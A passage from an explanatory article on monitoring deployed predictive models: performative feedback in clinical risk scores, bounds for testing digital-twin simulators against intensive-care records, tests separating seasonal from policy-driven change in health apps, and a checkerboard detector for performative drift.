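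In the 40% group, the refitted score is 24%. This is the correct risk for patients whose clinicians see a score of 40%, but after the update the clinicians see 24% and treat fewer of them. Suppose the share they treat is always twice the score. Since treatment halves the risk, each refit gives

$$\rho_{\text{new}}=0.4\,(1-0.5\times 2\rho_{\text{old}})=0.4\,(1-\rho_{\text{old}})$$

The score goes from 40% to 24%, then to 30.4% and 27.8%, and settles at 28.6%. At that value, it correctly predicts the complication rate that results from its own use, which is called stability in the theory of performative prediction. But the complication rate is now 28.6%, up from 24% under the original score.

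If clinicians react more sharply, the score may never settle. Suppose they treat 80% of the group when the score is at least 30% and nobody when it is lower. The score then alternates between 40% and 24% from one version to the next, and nobody in the group is treated when it is 24%.

Liley and colleagues proved a general version for cases where a higher score always leads to more intervention. In these cases, exactly one score matches the risk that results from acting on it. If a small rise from that score lowers the resulting risk by at least as much as the score rose, repeated refitting ends in an oscillation between two values, unless it starts at exactly that score. The proof assumes that every refit is perfect, so more data would not prevent the oscillation. They also constructed a case where a better method of fitting the score produces worse observed accuracy, which could lead a hospital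 to reject a real improvement.

The central bank that kept refitting its Phillips curve made a similar mistake by treating an effect of its own policy as a fact about the economy. Older data could help a hospital avoid this, but Liley and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell whether an old model became inaccurate because the patients changed or because clinicians acted on it. They also consider keeping the old score in use and adding a second one for the risk that remains. The 24% would then be correct, because clinicians would still be acting on the 40%. However, treatment might keep increasing with each added score, and in some of their simulations the scores varied chaotically.

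### What regulators ask for

Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says makers of AI devices should generally have a plan to monitor performance after sale and respond to changes, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. A 2019 FDA proposal would let manufacturers update a model if they monitor its performance. Liley and colleagues say this approach may be seriously flawed because refitting introduces bias.

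Most clinical AI tools in use never get a systematic re-evaluation, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians. Price, in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, writes that regular reporting to the FDA doesn't cover some problems, such as worse performance for particular groups of patients. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of the research, calls for more guidance on how to monitor these tools in practice.

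### Correcting for the effect of treatment

Ansari and colleagues object that Feng's charts lose power as clinicians' trust grows, which is also when the distortion is worst, and that an alarm doesn't tell the hospital how accurate the model now is. They propose estimating the effect of treatment separately and using it to correct the records. If $D$ is the complication, $A$ an alert and $E$ the model's effect on the complication rate among all patients, the rate that flagged patients would have had without the model is

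$$P(D\mid A)-\frac{E}{P(A)}$$

Suppose the model flags the 40% group, which is a quarter of all patients. Clinicians treated no one before, and now they treat 80% of this group, or 20% of all patients. Each treatment lowers the risk by 20 percentage points, so $E$ is $-0.2\times0.2=-0.04$. The corrected rate is $0.24+0.04/0.25=0.40$, which matches the score.

In simulations with a million patients, the corrected figures were close to the true values, while some uncorrected ones were off by more than half. But any error in the estimated treatment effect carries over to the correction. If the hospital thought treatment lowered the risk by 15 points instead of 20, the corrected rate would be 36%. The error matters less when the model changes who gets a treatment but not how many do, as with beds in a full intensive care unit, provided hidden confounding is the same before and after launch. The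 method also assumes the model affects care only through its alerts.

### Withholding alerts from a random few

A hospital could instead hide the score for a few randomly chosen patients. Their outcomes show what happens without the score, even if clinicians use unrecorded information. The hospital can then refit the score on these patients' outcomes without the bias that Liley and colleagues describe.

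Withholding alerts can harm patients. To estimate the 40% rate with a standard error of 2.5 points, the hospital must withhold alerts for about 384 patients. If clinicians never give the drug without an alert, about 61 of these patients will have a complication that the alert would have prevented. Liley and colleagues say this harm needs careful ethical consideration, and Ansari and colleagues think it becomes harder to justify once the model is part of standard care.

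The harm from withholding alerts grows with the distortion that withholding is meant to remove. In the example, the alert lowers the complication rate by 16 points, which is both the added risk to a patient whose alert is withheld and the error in the auditor's comparison. Withholding a useless alert would harm nobody, but then the ordinary records would already be accurate. Some alerts may be nearly useless. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that a sepsis model's AUROC in one regional health system fell to 0.53 after accounting for the common practice of muting repeated alerts. Early false alarms had silenced later alerts that might have been useful.

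Before launch, hospitals can test the model on local patients by running it without showing its predictions, which *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls silent deployment. This test can't detect changes that occur after launch.

After launch, the hospital might need to withhold alerts at random for only a short period. Random withholding works like the outside signal in the steam vessel, because it changes the treatment and is unrelated to the patient's condition. Here the alert raises the share of patients treated by 80 percentage points and lowers the complication rate by 16. If the alert affects patients only through the drug, the drug lowers risk by $16/0.8=20$ points, the number needed for Ansari and colleagues' correction. The hospital could then show every alert again and correct its records with the formula, repeating the trial if it had reason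 to think the drug's effect had changed.

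## A simulated patient tested on intensive-care records

A hospital that withholds alerts at random can measure what happens without them. Most medical records contain no such experiment, because doctors chose every treatment, often after noticing something they didn't write down. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2026) argues that records like these can show that a simulator is wrong but never that it is right. A *digital twin* is a simulator that predicts how a real patient or machine will respond to a series of actions.

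### Why records cannot certify a simulator

Cornish and colleagues call a twin *interventionally correct* if its simulated outcomes have the same distribution as the real outcomes would if doctors gave the same treatments to all patients of the same kind. This must hold for every kind of starting patient and every series of treatments. The twin doesn't have to predict each patient's outcome.

Suppose 70% of patients received a drug and averaged 0.6 on an outcome scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. To certify a twin's prediction for the drug, a tester needs the average that would have resulted if everyone had received it, which depends on how the other 30% would have responded. Their doctors may have seen that they were too frail to benefit, in which case they would have averaged 0.1. Or they may have been visibly recovering and would have averaged 0.9. The records are identical in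 both cases, but the overall average is 0.45 in the first and 0.69 in the second.

The general proof works the same way. If some patients did not receive a given series of treatments, we can change the outcomes they would have had under it without changing the records. Even infinite data couldn't tell us which outcomes are right, because the records are the same either way. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) draws the same distinction for health records in general: data can refute a hypothesis that has observable consequences, but can't confirm it while a rival model fits equally well.

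Comparing twins directly with the records can even favour the worse one. Similarly, a wrong model could match the car's log when the driver braked hard only where the road looked grippy. In a related example from Cornish and colleagues, drivers with old brake pads avoid braking hard, and the log omits the age of the pads. A twin that ignores old pads then matches the log better than one that correctly models both old and new pads.

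### A bound that holds whatever the doctors knew

The 30% who went without the drug could not have averaged less than 0 or more than 1 on it. The average if everyone had received it therefore lies between

$$0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0=0.42\quad\text{and}\quad0.7\times0.6+0.3\times1=0.72$$

A twin that predicts 0.8 must be wrong, because the other 30% would have to average $(0.8-0.42)/0.3=1.27$, which is above the top of the scale. A twin that predicts 0.5 passes the test, because the other 30% would only have to average 0.27. It would pass whether the true value were 0.5, 0.45 or 0.69.

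The economist Charles Manski published this kind of bound in 1990. Its width is the share of patients who did not get the treatment, here 0.3. As in model invalidation with bounded noise, the tester checks only whether any permitted explanation fits the data. Cornish and colleagues proved that the bound cannot be narrowed without further assumptions, since each end corresponds to a possible world that would produce the same records.

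A tester using real data also has to allow for chance. Cornish and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of error for any average of independent values with known limits. With this margin, rejecting the prediction of 0.8 at the 5% level takes about 1,150 patient records and the same number of simulated patients.

### Longer treatments, wider bounds

A twin for intensive care has to predict the effect of a series of treatments, and fewer patients follow a longer series. Suppose 70% of the remaining patients stay on the series each hour, and those who complete it always average 0.6:

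| Hours | Share who followed the whole series | Bound on the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.42 to 0.72 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.29 to 0.80 |
| 3 | 34% | 0.21 to 0.86 |
| 4 | 24% | 0.14 to 0.90 |

The prediction of 0.8 already survives at two hours, where the upper limit is 0.804.

Cornish and colleagues recover some precision by asking about narrower groups. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive with low blood pressure, and the series is one dose of a drug in each of the first two hours. In the first hour, 900 patients get the drug. Of these, 500 still have low pressure afterwards, and 475 of them get a second dose. The other 400 have recovered, and 100 of them get a second dose. In total, 575 patients had both doses and 425 did not, so the plain bound has a width of 0.425.

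The bound is narrower if the question covers only patients whose pressure would still be low after a first dose. The tester can leave out the 400 who recovered, but has to keep the 100 who never got the first dose, because nobody knows how they would have responded. Of the 600 patients who remain, 475 had both doses, so the width falls to 0.21. Some of the 100 may not belong in the group, but keeping them can only widen the bound, so it remains valid.

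### The test of the Pulse simulator

Cornish and colleagues applied this method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. They compared it with the first four hours of 11,677 stays by patients with sepsis, taken from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from 2001 to 2012. The treatments were intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The researchers sorted the doses of each into five levels, which makes 25 possible combinations per hour.

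They used 5% of the patients to choose the hypotheses and the other 11,094 to test them. Each hypothesis concerned one outcome at one hour, after one series of doses, in a group defined by sex, age and whether the outcome had been above or below its median at each hour. They kept only the 721 combinations that matched at least one patient in the 5%. For each combination, they tested whether Pulse's average was too low and whether it was too high, which made 1,442 hypotheses.

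The bound requires limits on the outcome, but quantities such as blood sodium have no obvious ones. The researchers therefore set limits at the 20th and 80th percentiles of values from comparable patients and replaced any value outside them with the nearest limit, in both the real and the simulated data.

With 1,442 tests at the 5% level, a perfect simulator could fail dozens of times by chance. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false rejection in the whole set to at most 5%. It uses each test's p-value, which is the lowest false-alarm rate at which the test would reject. The method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/1,442, the next smallest with 0.05/1,441, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

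The test rejected 85 hypotheses, or about 6%:

| Outcome | Rejected | Tested | Starting value in Pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 24 | 94 | default |
| Sodium | 21 | 94 | default |
| Potassium | 13 | 94 | default |
| Skin temperature | 10 | 86 | default |
| Calcium | 5 | 88 | default |
| Glucose | 5 | 96 | default |
| Arterial carbon dioxide | 3 | 70 | default |
| Bicarbonate | 2 | 90 | default |
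| Systolic blood pressure | 2 | 154 | patient's own |
| Mean blood pressure, arterial oxygen | 0 | 170 | default |
| Heart rate, breathing rate, diastolic pressure | 0 | 406 | patient's own |

The errors were consistent in direction. For example, Pulse's averages were too low for chloride and skin temperature, and too high for sodium and glucose.

Manski's original bounds, which don't use the measurements made during treatment, led to only 22 rejections among 690 hypotheses. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the bootstrap raised the new method's rejections from 85 to 281. The bootstrap estimates the margin of error by resampling the data, but its error guarantee is only approximate.

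Cornish and colleagues don't break the rejections down by treatment, but the records contain far more evidence about some treatments than others. Patients received neither fluids nor vasopressors in 36% of the recorded hours, and vasopressors in only 14%. When few patients in a group received a given series of doses, the bound is too wide to produce many rejections.

### What the rejections refute

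The last column of the table suggests a reason for many of the failures. Users of the tested version could enter a patient's age, sex, weight, heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure, but Pulse set everything else to default values. Outcomes that started at a default value account for 83 of the 85 rejections. The test rejected 9% of the hypotheses about these outcomes, compared with 0.4% of those about outcomes that started at the patient's own value.

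Pulse still does not meet the definition of correctness, because its predictions are wrong for patients with the characteristics that users can enter. But the error may come from the starting values rather than the simulated response to fluids or vasopressors. A developer would correct the starting values by letting users enter laboratory results, and would correct the response by changing the simulated physiology.

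The simulated treatment also differed from the real one. The researchers gave each simulated patient the median dose for the relevant level, even though the highest fluid level covered every rate above 214 millilitres an hour. Simulated patients also ate, drank and urinated in the third hour. Strictly, each rejection therefore applies to Pulse together with these choices.

### What surviving the test is worth

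The test rejected none of the 162 hypotheses about heart rate. Pulse may simulate heart rate well, or the test may have missed errors because the bounds were too wide or the groups too small. *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins* (Farzi, Kipps and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a twin should pass such a test only if the test had enough power to find an error. Even then, the paper counts the pass as a completed check and not as positive support for the twin's causal claims.

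The test also can never detect one kind of wrong twin. Suppose a company trains a twin on hospital records as if doctors had chosen treatments using only the recorded information. For the drug in the earlier example, the twin will predict 0.6, the average for the treated patients. This prediction always lies within the bound, because the untreated patients might have responded just as the treated ones did. If they were too frail to benefit and the true average is 0.45, the twin will still pass, however many records the tester collects. The test is therefore more useful for a simulator built from physiology, like Pulse, than for one trained on the same kind of records.

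Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee that the simulator will be accurate for later patients. Cornish and colleagues assume that patients respond the same way during testing and in use, and the records they used are now more than a decade old.

### Adding assumptions

If the doctors used only recorded information, the untreated patients would have averaged 0.6 too, and the tester could reject a prediction of 0.5 as well as one of 0.8. Cornish and colleagues prove that this assumption holds when the recorded state and the action completely determine what happens next. That may be true of some simple physical systems, but the assumption rarely holds for patients.

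A *sensitivity analysis* instead assumes a limit on the influence of hidden information. Suppose the untreated patients would have averaged within 0.2 of the treated ones, or between 0.4 and 0.8. The bound then narrows to between 0.54 and 0.66, which excludes 0.5. The records can't confirm the 0.2 limit, so the tester has to defend it on medical grounds or report how the result changes with other limits.

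Such limits are essential in *offline policy evaluation*, which uses old records to estimate how well a new way of choosing actions would work. Suppose the untreated patients averaged 0.3, so current practice averages $0.42+0.3\times0.3=0.51$, and a hospital wants to know whether treating everyone would be better. The assumption-free bound of 0.42 to 0.72 includes 0.51, so it can't answer the question. Such a bound can never show that a change is an improvement, because in the worst case every patient whose treatment changes gets the lowest possible outcome, which can't be better than what happened to them. With the 0.2 limit, treating everyone would average at least 0.54, which is better than current practice.

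Researchers have extended this approach to long series of decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) derives bounds on a policy's performance when hidden information has a limited influence. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) computes the narrowest bounds for processes with no fixed end, and demonstrates them in a toy grid world. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a cautious way to use such bounds, adopting a new policy only if its lower bound exceeds a set threshold. In *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, Bellot and Dhir (2026) developed a single model that takes a dataset and a causal question and returns bounds, so each new problem doesn't need its own optimisation. Their guarantee that the bounds are valid and tight applies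 in the limit of large datasets.

### Adding a small trial

A randomised trial removes the need to guess how untreated patients would have responded. Suppose the outcome is either 0 or 1, the true average with the drug is 0.6, and a twin predicts 0.5. Giving the drug to about 200 randomly chosen patients would reveal the error with roughly 80% probability. No number of ordinary records could reveal it without further assumptions.

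However, a trial that confirms the overall average doesn't confirm the twin for every kind of patient. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2025) proves a strong version of this for treatment effects estimated from records. Any trial leaves gaps, for instance between patients aged 61.2 and 61.3, and an estimate's error could be huge within a gap while barely affecting the trial's data. A test that wrongly confirms a bad estimate at most 5% of the time will therefore confirm a good one at most 5% of the time. A trial can still refute an estimate, but to confirm that its error is small for all patients, researchers have to assume that the error changes smoothly from one kind of patient to the next.

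Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, studied how to compare language models when users choose which model to use. A small experiment that assigns models at random shows how users rate different outputs, and a simulator reruns each model on stored requests to show what it would have produced. They proved that these two sources are enough to identify each model's average rating, under assumptions that include one-off requests instead of long conversations. The large log of users' own choices only makes the estimate more precise. Their simulator is reliable because it runs the actual models. A hospital can't rerun a patient, so it needs to test its simulator.

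Even a very large trial can't show how many patients a change of treatment would harm. Suppose half of patients do badly on drug A and half do badly on drug B. Switching from A to B harms nobody if the same patients do badly on both, but it harms half of all patients if the two halves are opposite. Each patient gets only one drug, so the trial's results are the same either way. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) therefore separates average effects, which testers can check, from claims about how the same patient's outcomes on the two drugs are related, which testers can only bound.

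Qi and Xiong (2026) derive such bounds for patient simulators in *Same Predictions, Different Harms*. In their main example, each drug leaves patients in one of three equally likely states, and half the patients in each state then do badly. If chance events before and after that point are independent, and later care and responses depend only on the state, the maximum share of patients harmed by switching drugs falls from half to a third. Even then, two simulators could agree on every measurable risk while one implies that switching harms nobody and the other implies that it harms a third of patients.

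## A health app and an alternating classifier

A simulator that fits old patient records may be wrong about today's patients, and any deployed model may be wrong once its new data stop resembling the old. The operator needs to know whether the policy or something else caused the change, because the remedies differ. Suppose a phone app reminds people to walk, and fewer of them now do so. If the reason is winter, the operator should refit the model. If the app has started sending too many reminders, sending fewer might restore the old response.

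### Separating the date from the policy

Write $p_{t,\pi}(s'\mid s,a)$ for the probability of the next state at time $t$ while policy $\pi$ is running. There are two null hypotheses to test, each for every state and action:

$$\text{time invariance:}\quad p_{t,\pi}(s'\mid s,a)=p_{t',\pi}(s'\mid s,a)$$

$$\text{policy invariance:}\quad p_{t,\pi}(s'\mid s,a)=p_{t,\pi'}(s'\mid s,a)$$

A policy that only leads the system into new states violates neither hypothesis, since both compare the same state and action.

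Suppose the app switches all its users on the same day from a policy of occasional reminders to one of daily reminders. Among people who have been sitting for an hour, the share who walk after a reminder falls from 40% to 25%. As with the fleet of cars, the date and the policy changed together, so the season could explain all of the 15-point drop or none of it. Data from more users would make the estimate of the drop more precise but wouldn't separate the effect of the season from that of the policy.

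Now suppose the operator splits the users into two groups, starts them on different policies and swaps the policies halfway:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | old policy, 40% | new policy, 25% | −15 |
| Group B | new policy, 26% | old policy, 31% | +5 |

If the season adds $\tau$ points in both groups and the new policy adds $\delta$, then $\tau+\delta=-15$ and $\tau-\delta=5$. The season therefore accounts for −5 points and the policy for −10. With 100 independent reminders in each cell, both estimates have a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the evidence is fairly good for a policy effect but weak for a seasonal one.

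The operator can also stagger the switch by keeping group B on the old policy until a third period, so that group B's change in the second period measures the season alone. Both designs assume that the season affects the two groups equally, which is more plausible if the operator assigns people to groups at random. With only one group, the operator can toss a coin each week to decide which policy runs. An outside trend could then match the switches only by chance, which becomes less likely with more weeks.

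Swapping has its own weakness, because a policy's effects may outlast it. If group B's users were still tired of reminders in period 2 and recovered only to 27%, the same equations would give −7 for the season and −8 for the policy.

Some apps have no separate versions to swap because an algorithm adjusts the policy after every response. For such cases, Nair and Janson (2023) developed a test of time invariance in *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data*. If the response to an action doesn't depend on time, the log entries could have come in a different order, so the test shuffles them and checks whether the real order shows an unusually strong trend. The algorithm would have been unlikely to produce some of the shuffled logs, so the test weights each one by the probability that the algorithm would have chosen its actions in that order.

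Suppose the algorithm repeats a reminder with probability 90% if it worked and 10% if it failed, and the log is: A worked, A worked, A failed, B failed. After the first reminder, the algorithm makes these choices with probability $0.9\times0.9\times0.9=0.729$. If the failed A came first instead, the probability would be $0.1\times0.9\times0.1=0.009$, so that order gets 1/81 of the observed order's weight. The test's false-alarm guarantee holds for a log of any length, but the analyst has to know the algorithm's probabilities, which a company knows for its own app but a hospital doesn't know for its doctors.

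### Medical interns and their step counts

*Testing stationarity and change point detection in reinforcement learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) looked for changes over time in the 2018 Intern Health Study, which followed medical interns, doctors in the first phase of their training in the United States. Each week, an app sent each intern suggestions for being more active with probability 1/4. A Fitbit recorded steps and sleep, and the interns reported their mood. People can get used to such messages or feel overwhelmed by them, so suggestions that help at first may later do harm.

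The test is about the *optimal Q-function*, which summarizes the mechanism. $Q_t(a,s)$ is the total reward, here steps, that the app can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$ and chooses as well as possible afterwards, with later steps counting for less. The null hypothesis is that $Q_t$ is the same at all times. If the mechanism and rewards are constant, so is $Q_t$, but $Q_t$ can also stay constant when the mechanism changes. For example, messages might begin to lower the interns' mood without affecting their later steps. Such a change matters to someone who relies on the model to predict mood, but not to someone who only wants to increase steps.

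Li and colleagues chose the narrower hypothesis because the full mechanism is hard to test when the state has many components. In *A Robust Test for the Stationarity Assumption in Sequential Decision Making*, Wang, Shi and Wu (2023) test the full mechanism with a method designed to tolerate errors in the models it fits.

For each possible change point $u$ between the start $T_0$ and the end $T$, Li and colleagues estimate $Q$ once from the data before $u$ and once from the data after it. Their simplest statistic is

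$$\max_u\ \sqrt{\frac{(u-T_0)(T-u)}{(T-T_0)^2}}\;\times\;\text{average of }\big|\hat Q_{\text{before }u}(a,s)-\hat Q_{\text{after }u}(a,s)\big|$$

The average runs over every state-action pair in the log, so rare pairs have little influence. The square root gives less weight to estimates from short stretches of data. It is 0.5 for a split in the middle and 0.3 for a split after the first tenth. Two other versions use the largest difference at any pair instead of the average.

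The statistic is positive even when nothing has changed, because both estimates contain noise. To measure how large it gets by chance, the researchers use a *multiplier bootstrap*. For each logged step, they compute the gap between the estimated $Q$ and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. They multiply each gap by a random draw from a standard normal distribution and calculate how far apart the two estimates would be if these were the only errors. They repeat this many times, and the p-value is the share of these artificial statistics that exceed the real one.

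In simulations with 100 time points and a change at the 50th, the test kept to its planned false-alarm rate. Its power grew with the number of people and with the amount of data from before the change. Gradual changes were harder to detect than sudden ones.

In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) ran a simulation modelled on the interns, with a change at time 25 of 50. They found too many false alarms when the tested stretch began exactly at the change. They explain that the first few states after a change are still unusual, because the old mechanism produced them. This can matter because an approximate fit depends on the states it is fitted to. For example, the best straight line through the curve $y=s^2$ has slope 1 if the states are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and slope 3 if they are spread evenly between 1 and 2.

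A new policy also changes which states occur, so it could cause the same kind of false alarm. This is consistent with the theory in the final version, in which the approximation errors before and after $u$ cancel if the mechanism and the logging policy are both constant. If either changes, the test needs a more accurate approximation.

### What changed for the interns

The researchers searched the first 22 weeks of the study for the most recent change. They started with the last few of those weeks and added earlier ones until the test rejected the hypothesis of no change. Among 141 interns in emergency medicine, they placed the change six weeks before the end of the 22 weeks. Among 211 interns in pediatrics, they placed it five weeks before the end, the latest date their search allowed, and the p-values suggested an earlier change as well. They found no change among 125 interns in family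 practice.

They then learned two policies for each specialty, one from all 22 weeks and one from only the weeks after the change. They used the remaining four weeks to estimate how well each policy would do, without any intern using it. In the 2022 version, the recent data gave the better policy for emergency medicine, with an estimated 8,237 steps a day against 8,108. For pediatrics, the recent data gave a slightly worse policy, with 7,883 against 7,925. Li and colleagues suggest that the interns in pediatrics had gone back to responding as they did before the earlier change, so the old data were useful again.

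The app followed the same random rule throughout, so a switch of policy can't explain the changes. The policy could still have caused them, because the interns had received more messages by the later weeks and may have become used to them. This habituation coincides with the change of season, so the test can't separate the two, but the trial's randomisation could help. After 16 weeks, an intern had received suggestions in four weeks on average, but by chance some had received them in two and others in six. If only the interns with many earlier messages had stopped responding, habituation would be the more likely cause.

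Li and colleagues also warn about a rival detector that tracks only how often each state and reward occurs. A change in the logging policy alters these frequencies, so the detector might raise an alarm even if the interns respond exactly as before.

### A variable missing from the record

A log can violate both hypotheses even when people's responses have not changed. Suppose that 40% of rested people and 20% of tired people walk after a reminder, in every season and under every policy, but the app doesn't record tiredness. If three-quarters of the recipients are rested in summer and one-quarter in winter, the logged walking rate drops from 35% to 25%. A new policy that sends reminders later in the evening could produce the same drop. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) describes a related case, *confounder drift*, in which associations in the data change but the causal effects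 do not.

Fatigue from too many reminders works the same way. If the state included each person's number of recent reminders, the response at a given number might be the same under both policies, and the −10 in the table would disappear. Whether a policy has changed the mechanism therefore depends partly on what the operator records. The policy still causes the lower response, but a model that includes the number of recent reminders can predict it.

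When a model's state leaves out a relevant variable, earlier states often help predict the next one even when the present state is known. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) reviews tests for this. One example uses eight weeks of hourly data on blood glucose, food, exercise and insulin from six people with diabetes. Two tests rejected the hypothesis that the last one, two or three hours contain everything relevant, but neither rejected it for four.

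However, these tests can't detect a missing variable that takes a fresh random value each time, such as whether the phone is in another room. If people gradually leave their phones elsewhere more often, the response to reminders will decline and time invariance will fail, even though the past never helped to predict the next response.

### Relations that survive a change of policy

Invariance can also help identify which variables a model needs. In 2019, Niklas Pfister, Peter Bühlmann and Jonas Peters published a version of *invariant causal prediction* for data ordered in time. For a given outcome, it tests every set of possible predictors to see whether the regression on that set stays the same throughout the record. It keeps only the predictors that appear in every set that passes. If the outcome's own mechanism never changed and the data include all its causes, the remaining predictors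 are direct causes, except with a small error probability that the analyst chooses.

The central bank that refitted its Phillips curve is an example. When it raised planned inflation from zero to 2.5%, its fitted line moved from $U=5-\pi$ to $U=7.5-\pi$, so inflation alone fails the test. With expected inflation added, the relation is $U=5-\pi+\pi^e$ in every period, so the two variables together pass. If the bank had kept to one plan throughout, inflation alone would also have passed, and the method would not have identified expected inflation as a cause.

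The bank needed a property that economists call super exogeneity. In 1983 Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard defined a variable as *super exogenous* if, roughly, its relation to the outcome can be estimated without modelling how policymakers set the variable, and the relation stays the same when they set it differently. The Lucas critique is a warning that the relation may change when policy does.

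In 1993, Engle and Hendry published a test of whether a relation is invariant to shifts in policy. The analyst first models how policymakers set the variable, including any shifts in their rule, and then adds terms for those shifts to the equation for the outcome. If the relation is invariant, the added terms should have coefficients of zero. For the bank, the term to add is planned inflation. The public expects the plan, so the fitted equation becomes $U=5-\pi+1\times\text{plan}$. The plan's coefficient is 1 instead of 0, so the bank should not use its old line to judge a new plan.

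This test has the same difficulty with dates as the app did. If an oil shock raised unemployment in the same month as the only policy change, the added term would include the effect of the shock. Several policy changes at unrelated dates make such a coincidence less likely.

### A classifier that swaps its predictions

Li and colleagues studied a log made under a constant policy. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) instead change the policy on purpose and check whether the data change in response. They do this to detect *performative drift*, in which a model's predictions affect which cases arrive later. For example, a bank that approves loans for a certain type of applicant may attract more applicants of that type.

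Their *checkerboard detector* temporarily replaces the bank's classifier. It divides applicants into two regions by one feature, such as income. For the first 1,000 applicants, it predicts "will repay" for everyone in one region and "will default" for everyone in the other, regardless of how likely they are to repay. It swaps the predictions for the next 1,000 and keeps alternating. The alternation repeats the app's swap many times, with income regions in place of groups of users.

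Within each trial of 1,000 cases, the detector compares the first 100 with the last 100. If correct predictions attract similar cases, the share of correct predictions rises during the trial. After the swap, different cases get the correct predictions, and the share rises again. If instead more good borrowers with high incomes are applying for some outside reason, this raises the share while the detector predicts "will repay" for high incomes and lowers it after the swap, so the effects tend to cancel over many trials.

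The researchers simulated streams of 100,000 cases, with 50 repetitions per setting and a significance level of 0.01. They set the strength of the drift by choosing how much each matching prediction changed the frequency of similar cases. In one experiment, predictions made similar cases rarer, as when spammers abandon messages that a filter catches. The detector raised an alarm in all runs at a strength of 0.01, in half of them at 0.001 and in 4% at 0.0001. With no performative drift, it raised an alarm in 10% of runs.

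Sudden outside changes did little harm unless they came more often than the swaps. A slow outside change could mislead the detector if a cluster of cases moved from one region to the other before a trial ended.

Gower-Winter and colleagues also tried two standard drift detectors. ADWIN did better than the checkerboard when it ran alongside a simple threshold classifier, but it can't distinguish performative drift from outside drift. DDM, which detects rising errors, detected no drift because the drift was making the classifier's predictions come true.

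### More false alarms than planned

Across all the experiments without performative drift, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0 to 20%, or up to ten of the 50 runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but a test at the 0.01 level should raise a false alarm in about 1% of runs. The detector tests two classes separately in each run, which could raise that rate to 2% at most.

The paper's pseudocode suggests a reason. For each trial, it adds $a$, the change in the share of correct predictions, to one list and $-a$, the change in the share of wrong predictions, to another. It then applies a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the numbers in one list tend to be larger than those in the other. The test assumes that the lists are independent, but the second list is the first with the signs flipped, so the test counts each chance fluctuation twice.

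With many trials, this doubles the variance of the test statistic. The 1% threshold of 2.58 standard deviations then becomes $2.58/\sqrt2=1.82$ standard deviations, which chance alone exceeds about 7% of the time. The chance of a false alarm for at least one of the two classes is about 13%. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, this could explain most of the gap, since a rate measured over 50 runs easily varies by 5 points or more.

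A signed-rank test on the single list of changes would remove this error. It would be better still to toss a coin before each trial to decide which region gets which prediction. If predictions have no influence, the stream would have been the same whatever the coin showed, so the analyst can repeat the tosses on a computer, recalculate the statistic each time and check whether the real value is unusual. This test keeps false alarms at 1% whatever the outside drift looks like. With a fixed schedule, an outside cycle that repeats every 2,000 cases would look just like an effect of the predictions.

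### A stream that has settled

The bank might want to keep its own classifier running for some applicants during the test. Gower-Winter and colleagues tried this with the threshold classifier, which predicts one class for feature values above zero and the other for the rest. The checkerboard detected the drift in all runs when it handled every case. The detection rate fell to 58% when the classifier handled a quarter of the cases, and to 4% when it handled half.

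The reason is that the classifier had already reshaped the stream. Cases that matched its predictions had become so common that almost every value above zero belonged to one class and almost every value below zero to the other. The predictions still caused this mix of cases, but the mix had stopped changing, so the detector, which looks for changes during a trial, had nothing to detect. The hospital score that settled at 28.6% had reached a similar state, which researchers call performative stability.

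The detector can also miss an influence that takes effect immediately. If the preventive care in Fybish and Susnjak's readmission example works from the start of a trial, the share of correct predictions is as low at the start as at the end, so the detector records no change.

### What the swaps cost

Each region gets each prediction half the time, so the checkerboard is wrong in half of all cases, however easy they are. Over 100,000 cases, it makes 50,000 errors, compared with 10,000 for a classifier that is right 90% of the time. For a bank, these errors are loans to people who will default and refusals to people who would have repaid. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate errors may be infeasible or unethical. A bank could restrict the swaps to applicants its model is unsure about, but the test would then cover only those applicants.

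The researchers know of no real dataset with confirmed performative drift, so they added artificial drift to three existing ones. The detector worked well on data about drinking water and loans but failed on credit-card fraud, where only 0.172% of transactions are fraudulent. At that rate, a window of 100 cases usually contains no fraud. The test would also have been expensive, since half of the honest transactions would have been labelled as fraud.

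### Acting on an alarm

Operators usually respond to a drift alarm by retraining the model, and many judge the detector by whether retraining helps. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, argue that an improvement doesn't show that the alarm was right, because frequent retraining on recent data often helps anyway. In their comparison of methods on 11 real or partly real data streams, a simple classifier had a median rank of 12 when it restarted at regular intervals, and 14 and 16 when it restarted on alarms from DDM and ADWIN. For the same reason, the extra steps predicted for the emergency-medicine interns are weak evidence of a real change.

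They also show that the apparent size of a change depends on how the analyst divides the data. In their example, the average of a stream rises gradually from 0 to 10, but the averages of its first and second halves differ by only 5.

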